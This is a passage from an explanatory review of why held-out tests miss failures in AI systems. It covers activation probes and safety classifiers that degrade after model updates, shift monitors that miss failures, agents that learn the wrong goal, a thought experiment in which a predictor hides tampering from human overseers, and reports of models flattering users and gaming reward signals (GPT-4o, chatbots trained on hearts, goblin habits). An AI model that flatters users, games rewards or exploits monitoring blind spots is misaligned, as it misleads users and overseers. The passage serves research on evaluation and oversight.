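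Generalising from 17 datasets to the next one is also hard. For an average of 17 independent results, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 33 points at 95 percent confidence, however many prompts each dataset contains. These 17 results aren't even independent, because the probes share most of their training data.

Choosing training prompts that block the shortcut may work better than correcting for it afterwards. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, which matches harmless prompts with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. On types of prompt left out of training, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier, so they had learned something beyond vocabulary. On prompts from other sources, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent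 of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### A shared task with a different test set

Classifiers that read text directly have the same weakness. PAN, an annual series of text-analysis competitions, asked teams in 2026 to decide whether a language model's written reasoning was safe. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes three kinds of query that prompted the reasoning: requests for harmful content, disguised attacks, and harmless queries containing risky words.

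*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa language model had a macro-F1 score of 0.834 in validation but 0.448 on the official test. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if safe and unsafe reasoning were equally common. The training examples were in one language and usually 8,000 to 12,000 characters long, while the test examples were in more than 15 languages and averaged 424 characters.

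Condrey argues that validation favours features that stop working on new data. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in validation than a classifier based on word counts but lower on the test, so choosing between them by validation score would have picked the wrong one. The word-count classifier scored 0.793 in validation and 0.500 on the test. The results don't fully support Condrey's claim that the model with the best validation score did worst on the test, since a simpler model scored 0.502 in validation and only 0.362 on the test. Condrey did better by asking general language models to judge the examples, reaching 0.66 with a combination of their judgments. The winning team scored 0.75.

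### Probes after a model update

A probe can also fail on the same prompts if developers update the language model but keep the old probe and threshold, because the update changes the model's activations.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two language models after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in about 2 percent of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 percent, depending on the method. Probes that detect harmful prompts lost at least that much in 36 percent of tests across all updates. Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information was still present but the old probe's direction no longer matched it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports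 that AUC fell by roughly 8 to 10 points after one model was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests but changed little after quantization.

Tsatsos's probes were more stable. Each was trained on a base model and applied unchanged to two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model, with AUC changes ranging from −0.015 to +0.053. Of the four kinds of probes in Duan's study, those trained on XSTest were also the most stable, so the choice of training data may partly explain the stability of Tsatsos's probes.

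A probe's threshold can stop working even when its AUC is stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and kept them fixed through updates between publicly released models. After one update to Mistral-7B, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while the AUC fell by only 0.0058. After another, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8 to 36.5 percent, and the AUC again barely moved. The share of harmless prompts flagged changed by at least a factor of two in 11 of 18 tests, yet none of the 18 probes would have counted as out of date under Duan's criteria, which use AUC.

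Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution and a probe's threshold flags 1 percent of them. The threshold then lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and the probe flags about 15 percent of harmless prompts. The AUC stays the same because the order of the scores has not changed. In the actual updates, the spread of the scores often changed too.

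This fault can be repaired without new labels. Shire and Kim recomputed the threshold from stored harmless prompts, and the false-alarm rate returned to within 2 percent of its target in all nine tests of their first group. However, the repaired probe may catch fewer harmful prompts than it did before the update. In the Mistral example with 15 percent false alarms, it caught 39.6 percent of them before the update and 35.1 percent after the repair.

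### Watching for a shift during use

Developers can also monitor a detector while it is running. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample from normal use. It calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

$$D=\max_x\big|F_{\text{recent}}(x)-F_{\text{reference}}(x)\big|$$

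where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, and raises an alarm when D exceeds a preset limit. No labels are needed.

Leong ran 800 simulations with four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift, including paraphrases and a mixture of languages. In 86.8 percent of them, the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream with no shift triggered no alarm. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. False alarms occurred in 2.0 to 9.5 percent of the streams with no shift, depending on the classifier. When the harmless prompts came from several sources, as they would in real use, false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless the limit was recalibrated on representative traffic.

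These figures measure how well the monitor detects a change in scores. Leong states that they do not measure how well it detects a loss in accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so a classifier that correctly gave the new prompts high scores would also have set off the alarm. In one of the five conditions, the monitor still raised alarms even though the software had cut long texts after 1,000 characters, leaving only harmless filler in 200 of the 300 examples.

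Shire and Kim tested the same statistic on probe scores before and after model updates. It flagged 96.6 percent of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, but also 45.7 percent of the other cases. A check that estimated the false-alarm rate from stored harmless prompts flagged 91.8 percent of the first group and only 10.2 percent of the second. This check was more specific because it measured the false-alarm rate directly, but it does not measure how many harmful prompts the probe misses.

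A monitor of this kind will also miss some of the worst failures. If a classifier gives unfamiliar harmful prompts the same low scores as ordinary harmless ones, the distribution of scores does not change and the monitor won't detect them. Finding these errors requires labeling a sample of the prompts that the classifier passed. If one passed prompt in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about two harmful ones.

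## Game agents that learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin

Reward models and detectors produce scores, so a developer can at least look at what they score highly. With an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a developer can infer the goal only from the agent's actions.

The standard demonstration that an agent can learn the wrong goal uses CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps from left to right past monsters and other obstacles. A program generates the levels, so new ones are always available. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, each level has a single coin at the end, hitting an obstacle kills the agent, and only collecting the coin earns a reward.

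In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, and when it did collect the coin, it was mostly by luck. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and a different training algorithm. Making the coin invisible barely changed the agent's average reward.

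### Why new levels could not reveal the problem

On an ordinary level, an agent that reaches the end also collects the coin. Agents with either goal would therefore get the same score on any number of held-out levels like these, just as the length judge matches the quality judge when every better answer is longer. A high score does show that an agent has learned to play, because one that had memorized sequences of moves would fail on new levels, but it is no evidence of which goal the agent learned.

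*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports tests of maze agents on levels where the intended goal and the proxy coincide and on levels where they differ. In two of its three tasks, agents scored high on the first kind of level regardless of the training method or the mix of levels they had trained on. Only the second kind showed which agents had learned the proxy instead of the intended goal.

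Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a loss of skill, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a 3D world that earned rewards for visiting colored spheres in a hidden order. In training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner, incurred repeated penalties, and scored far below an agent that moved at random. The agent could observe the penalties, so it had the information it needed to change course.

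Koch and colleagues also tried a formal test to distinguish the two failures. They generated paths through a grid and compared how probable each path was for an agent heading to some goal square and for a simple device that reacts only to what is in front of it. A memorized route that broke down from a new starting point had a 7 percent probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. That probability was 99.99 percent both for paths to the true goal and for paths to its old location. The test can therefore confirm that an agent is pursuing a goal, but not that the goal is the intended one.

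"Reach the end" is only one of several wrong rules that fit ordinary CoinRun levels. The agent's network includes a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and is used in training. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The team then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, while the part of the network that chooses actions had learned to move right.

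### How much variation is enough

One remedy is to move the coin during training. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin at a random position in 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of levels. Moving the coin in just 2 percent of levels cut how often agents reached the end without it to roughly a third of the original rate. More variation reduced this further, although agents died or got stuck more often.

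Shah and colleagues changed how far the coin could move instead of how often it moved. Training with coins spread over the last 20 percent of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere in the level at test time.

Such a small change in the data can alter what an agent learns but still be too small for a held-out score to detect reliably. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that a standard agent picked up a randomly placed coin in 59.1 percent of levels, mostly by running into it. If 2 percent of the validation levels had randomly placed coins, such an agent would score at most 0.8 points below one that never missed a coin, a difference of about 16 levels in 2,000. This is well within the three-point margin from Hoeffding's inequality. Those levels can still affect training because running past the coin earns nothing there.

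These results suggest that more varied data solve the problem, provided that somebody knows what to vary. The CoinRun researchers knew because they had designed the game's ambiguity themselves. Shah and colleagues point out that real training data have countless features that never change, and that developers often overlook the relevant ones even in image classification. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange someone's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. The goals "book a restaurant" and "book what the user prefers" could have led to the same behavior throughout training, and few developers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

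How much variation is needed also depends on the task. In one of Koch and colleagues' mazes, the cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. It kept going there until the team scattered the cheese over a large region during training.

Sometimes the agent creates the new situation itself. In another game, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting apples and penalized it when monsters caught it. Shields protected it and destroyed any monster that hit them. An agent trained on games of 25 steps learned to collect shields, which is sensible while monsters are around. In games of 200 steps, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. This behavior would rarely have appeared in held-out games of 25 steps, because monsters were almost always present in them. Training on games of 100 steps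 fixed the problem, but a developer would first have had to realize that game length mattered.

### Learning from unlabeled levels

Armstrong and colleagues tried to find the alternative goal automatically, using a method called concept extrapolation. An agent trained on ordinary levels explored 50 levels with moved coins, recording images from the first 50 steps of each without receiving any rewards. An algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions. In CoinRun, one candidate rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the correct one, and the agent trained further on that reward. In a more cautious version, the agent trained on the average of the two rewards, without a human choice.

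| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Concept extrapolation, average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| Concept extrapolation, reward chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The test used 50,000 levels, so chance in the choice of levels can't explain these differences. Armstrong and colleagues also show the agent turning back for a coin that the standard agent ignored. But the test covers only one game, the algorithm is proprietary, and the company that owns it ran the experiment. Unlike the standard agent, the new agents had also practiced on levels with moved coins, which may explain some of the gain.

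The method reduces what a developer has to foresee. It didn't require anyone to identify the coin's position as the spurious feature or label the new levels, but it did require levels in which the coin had moved, because ordinary levels give no reason to prefer either candidate.

### Choosing a tool from an irrelevant cue

Language-model agents can learn similar shortcuts when they choose a tool. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 500 factual questions and 500 math problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward for a correct final answer. In each training run, the researchers added a cue to all the factual questions and none of the math problems. One cue looked like a record number from a web index, another was a tag with the word "reference", and the third was an instruction for formatting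 the answer. None indicated whether a question required a search.

The team then gave the agent math problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often the agent searched the web on hard problems similar to those in training and on grade-school problems from another dataset.

| Cue | Hard problems, with cue | Hard problems, without | Grade-school problems, with cue | Grade-school problems, without |
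|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index record | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Answer format | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. Held-out questions from the training mixture could not have revealed this habit, because no math problem there carried a cue. Even on the stress test, counting correct answers would sometimes have missed it, because an agent can search needlessly and still solve the problem. With the web-index cue, accuracy on grade-school problems fell only from 84.4 to 83.0 percent. The habit was easier to notice with the format cue, which lowered accuracy on the same problems from 93.4 to 81.6 percent.

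Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding cues associated with programming to the math problems. The resulting agent did not run noticeably more code on factual questions than agents trained without the cues. They suggest that an agent forms the shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent, while accuracy on math stayed between 45 and 50 percent.

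The cue's meaning also mattered, since needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points when the team put programming cues on the factual questions. The competence-based explanation is plausible, but it relies on a comparison between two tasks that differ in many other ways, with one training run per condition.

Removing this shortcut took far more counterexamples than removing the one in CoinRun. The researchers repeated the format experiment with some of the cues on math problems. When math problems made up 20 percent of the cued questions, the cue still raised searches on hard problems by 11.7 points, compared with 21.7 points when there were none. At 30 percent the effect vanished. One likely reason is that running past the coin forfeits the reward, whereas a needless search often doesn't reduce it, and counterexamples help less when both rules earn the same reward.

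Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by changing the reward. Another language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the agent's reward by half the value of a correct answer. Searches on math problems with the cue fell to 0.3 percent or less, with no general loss of accuracy. The published results for this reward cover only math, so they don't show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

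### When nobody can move the coin

All these remedies require someone who can recognize the right outcome. A person can see whether an agent has reached the coin, and a judge can tell that a math problem doesn't require a web search. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers what happens when people can't check the outcome.

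In the thought experiment, a vault protects a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a fake. To predict that video correctly, the model has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, even though the video shows nothing wrong.

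The developers therefore add a reporter, a part of the network that reads these internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple situations in which people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would answer all of these training questions correctly. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers are the same wherever people judge correctly, so they would get the same training loss and the same score on any held-out questions of that kind. Their answers differ when a plan fools people, which is when the developers need the reporter.

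Labeling mistakes give the human simulator a higher score than the direct translator because the simulator copies them. If people mislabel 1 percent of the situations, the direct translator scores 99 percent and the human simulator scores 100 percent. Hurried labeling similarly raises the score of a reward model that judges length.

The report looks for training data that would separate the two reporters, as a moved coin separates the two goals in CoinRun. One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that people could discover, and the operator exploits one. An observer who doesn't think of it will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer will give wrong answers in training. But a reporter that imitates an ideal observer who checks all 100 would match every label and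 still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

AI assistants might help people understand such attacks. Christiano and colleagues reply that even if the assistants are honest, training a predictor may produce knowledge faster than they can explain it, so explaining everything could take far more computation than building the vault's AI. A more speculative proposal is to search for the model of the world that would best help people predict the videos, and have them adopt it. That model might have no concept corresponding to "diamond", in which case people couldn't use it to label anything they care about.

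Because the data can't separate the reporters, the other approach adds a penalty to training that should favor the direct translator. The report gives a counterexample to each version.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favor the translator | How the simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Translating concepts should be simpler than modeling all of a person's reasoning | With a large enough predictor, the translation becomes more complex than the person |
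| Computation | The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | Simulating a person is cheap if the training questions require only easy reasoning |
| Reliance on the predicted video | The translator can get its answer from earlier steps in the calculation | Early steps may already show that people will notice nothing, before they show whether a theft occurs |
| Working with many predictors | A translator fits only one predictor, while a simulator needs only the video | The simulator can include a check that makes it fail with any other predictor |
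| Inconsistency between situations | True answers should fit together without extra effort | The simulator can learn to pass whatever consistency checks people apply |

Christiano and colleagues consider the penalties on computation and inconsistency the hardest to defeat, and they leave open whether some version could work. ARC later wrote in a call for proposals, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, that it had found a counterexample to every strategy it had thought of so far.

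These counterexamples show that the methods aren't guaranteed to work, but they don't establish that training would actually produce a human simulator. The report deliberately considers the worst case, and it describes as plausible that a reporter trained only on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since the predictor already contains the information. Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

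The disagreement is therefore about which reporter tends to result from training, and a held-out score can't settle that. CoinRun gives only weak evidence on the question. Koch and colleagues suspect that their agent learned to run right because that rule is simpler to carry out than finding the coin, but for a reporter the simpler rule could be either translation or simulation, depending on how closely the predictor's concepts match human ones.

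## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which passed its tests and flattered users

People can reward the wrong behavior even when they can read every answer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Yet the update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users who tried it before the launch had liked it.

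### From training to withdrawal

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's engineers tested many small changes to training separately, then combined them in one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked it. The April update included changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers.

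OpenAI then reviewed the combined model in several ways. Offline evaluations scored it on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. Staff who knew the company's standards for model behavior spent time talking to it. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of ChatGPT users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

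The offline results generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, but some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

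The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). They report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, also had problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them.

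### How small changes could tip the balance

Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback, which can favor agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a plain one, and each of three changes to training raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.4 points. The flattering answer is then 0.6 points behind after one change, 0.2 behind after two, and 0.2 ahead after all three. If the two answers were equally probable before optimization and β is 0.1, the closed form for the optimal policy gives the flattering answer 0.2 percent of the probability after one change, 12 percent after two, and 88 percent after three. Tests of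 each change separately would therefore almost never produce the flattering answer.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is an inference, and OpenAI presents it as an early assessment. Before launch, the company measured the model's performance on offline evaluations and users' reactions in the A/B test, but it has given no figures for either. Its account also omits the weights of the reward signals and any comparison with the same model trained without the thumbs ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But if the March version was already sycophantic, the signal added in April can explain only the increase in sycophancy.

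### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

An experiment at Meta comes much closer to isolating the effect of user approval. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can react to a reply with a heart, which they do about once in a thousand replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart.

This reward model passed two demanding tests. It had an AUC of 0.85 on 5,000 conversations that took place after those in its training data. The team also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to earn hearts. Those scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in A/B tests with real users.

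The team then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users, compared with the first version | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
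| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

A million prompts yield only about a thousand hearts, so the 95 percent interval for the smaller increase is wide, from about 1 to 19 percent. The larger increase is clear, with an interval from 19 to 37 percent. The reward model therefore correctly predicted what users would do, even after the team optimized against it. But the chatbot's helpfulness fell by 16 percent in the third version, at least according to a separate reward model trained on annotators' judgments.

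Some of the change came from a spurious feature. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The third version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished talking. Both optimized versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first. The team had checked for a preference for long answers and found little sign of one (a correlation of 0.10), but that check could not detect a preference for farewells.

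The chatbot also became more cheerful. In this case, the reward model may simply have learned what people like. High-scoring replies were often warm and encouraging. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and they warn against using it alone to approve new versions.

### Why real users did not expose the problem

OpenAI's A/B test avoided the main weakness of a held-out test, because ChatGPT users asked their own questions and judged answers from the optimized model itself. A gap between test and deployment data can therefore explain only part of the failure.

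The trial still differed in some ways from the full release. It covered a small number of users, and OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Praise that pleases someone today may irritate them after a week. A longer trial might have picked up that irritation, but it could also have kept producing good results, because OpenAI was judging the model partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback it had trained on. Training on those ratings should improve them whether or not the answers get better.

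Flattery could also raise the other metrics, since people can prefer a flattering answer and come back for more. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the trial were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI eventually launched. Replacing thumbs ratings with return visits would therefore have favored the same model.

This is mainly the third kind of failure, in which the labels measure the wrong thing. No test measured flattery, and OpenAI took short-term approval as evidence of quality.

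The A/B test was also a form of best-of-n selection. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update, kept the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. OpenAI launched the version that stood out. Suppose the finalists' quality and flattery varied independently and to the same degree, and users rewarded both equally. Then, on average, half of the winner's lead in approval would have come from flattery, even in a trial with unlimited users.

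OpenAI had already decided that its models shouldn't be sycophantic, and a model can fail that standard while its users are happy. A person who asks whether a bad business plan is good may enjoy hearing yes and still lose money. The standard therefore still applies if, as someone might object, users are the best judges of what they want and the complaints after launch came from a vocal minority. Average approval may well have stayed high, as OpenAI's accounts include no approval figures from after the launch.

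The expert testers came closest to measuring the right thing, because their job was to compare the model's behavior with OpenAI's principles. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy before launch. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. Either way, OpenAI had a warning from people who were judging more than whether they liked the answers, and it gave more weight to users' reports of what they liked.

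A stress test could have made that warning harder to dismiss. The method already existed, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its release process.

### Changes to the release process

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative judgments if necessary, even when A/B tests look good. These changes address the failure directly because they add evidence other than user approval.

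OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Their feedback could help if they describe what is wrong, but asking more people whether they like a model repeats the measurement that had failed. OpenAI's first account promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That target is harder to train on. Han and colleagues caution that long-term outcomes, such as whether a person keeps using a chatbot, can be much harder to predict from individual replies.

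GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first major test of the new approach. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers from the main model were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

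The A/B figures are the stronger evidence because they come from real traffic and measure sycophancy itself. They still depend on how OpenAI identifies sycophantic answers. If OpenAI used the same scoring method for training and evaluation, GPT-5 could have learned to avoid what that method detects while flattering people in other ways.

OpenAI later released a model despite a worse offline result on self-harm. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for ChatGPT's new default models that August, has no section on sycophancy but includes simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. On the self-harm test, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7 percent for the previous default model to 90.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in online trials, and it launched the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. Both results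 could be right, because the offline test deliberately uses difficult cases, and a model can get worse in rare situations without a visible change in ordinary traffic.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Other researchers have not found a general decline in sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared language models by release date and found that every one gave users more supporting considerations than opposing ones. The trend since 2024 has been slightly upward, but too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.136). *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0, not significantly different from the generation 2.0 score.

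Newer models still give in to pressure from users in longer conversations. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a user who pushes for a particular answer over five messages. Across 390 scenarios, eight current models failed between 26.2 and 64.4 percent of the time, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 27.4 percent. The team selected scenarios for difficulty, so these rates overstate how often the models flatter people in ordinary use. Of the failures that the automated judge cited, 94 percent came after the model's first reply, so a test that scores only the first reply would miss most of them.

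The same experiment shows why a sycophancy score can't certify a model either. When the team instructed the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell to 3.1 percent and that of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 64.4 to 7.4 percent. A developer measuring only sycophancy would have seen this large improvement but missed that the models also became colder. In a separate set of 110 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had shared in 15.5 percent of conversations, up from 0.9 percent, and Gemini did so in 41.8 percent, up from 5.5 percent.

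A more carefully written instruction avoided most of this drawback. It cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate to 8.2 percent without making the model colder, though Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned the instruction to their own scoring rules. They advise against using their judge as a reward signal, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of those rules. They also conclude that no change to training has yet been shown to fix sycophancy.

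### A reward for goblins

OpenAI has since described another reward signal that favored a habit of style. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality that accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favor outputs with those words in 76.2 percent of datasets. The comparison was easy once somebody suspected the words, but OpenAI included them in its first check only because a safety researcher had happened to notice a few. By then the habit had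 spread beyond Nerdy. As goblin mentions became more common under that personality during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it, and OpenAI found many examples in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to avoid mentioning goblins.

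## A length correction that passed validation and made the model overconfident

When researchers told GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, it became less sycophantic but colder. Correcting a reward can have a similar side effect, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution. Training stops exploiting the bias that developers removed and exploits another instead. The team produced an example with a simple length penalty, then proved that validation scores can't rule out the problem.

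### Twelve training runs

The policy was a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The team trained it on general user prompts against Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard-topping reward model that Fein and colleagues had tested for biases. For each prompt, the policy wrote four answers, and the training algorithm made the higher-scoring ones more probable. The reward was

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in }y}{100}$$

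where r is the reward model's score. The team used three values of λ (0, 4 and 8) and trained four policies with each, changing only the random seed. At λ = 8, an answer that is 34 tokens shorter gains 2.7 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size corresponds to a 94 percent chance of being preferred, so the penalty is strong.

The team then tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions and 1,000 trivia questions. For each trivia question, the model wrote an answer and stated the probability that it was right. In a separate test for sycophancy, a simulated user questioned the model's answers, and the team counted how often the model abandoned a correct one. The table gives averages over the four seeds.

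| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The AUC here measures how well stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have approved the strongest penalty, since it shortened answers by a sixth with no apparent loss of accuracy. But the model had also started getting most trivia questions wrong, with a stated confidence of 84 percent.

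The same training without a penalty (λ = 0) left trivia accuracy, confidence and AUC about where they had started, so the penalty caused the damage. A comparison with the untrained model alone could not have shown this, because reinforcement learning can change a model's confidence by itself. The drop in AUC with the penalty also rules out the harmless explanation that the model was expressing the same doubts with higher numbers, since that would have kept the answers in the same order.

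The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 extra points came from the fall in accuracy. The size of that fall is uncertain because the four seeds differed widely. The 95 percent interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29 to 52 percent, but all of it is below the interval for λ = 0. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance.

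Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by the extra words needed to express doubt. Reward models already give hedged answers lower scores, so a length penalty adds a second reason to leave the doubt out. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after training. It also doesn't clearly explain the fall in accuracy. The experiment used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single language model judged all the trivia answers.

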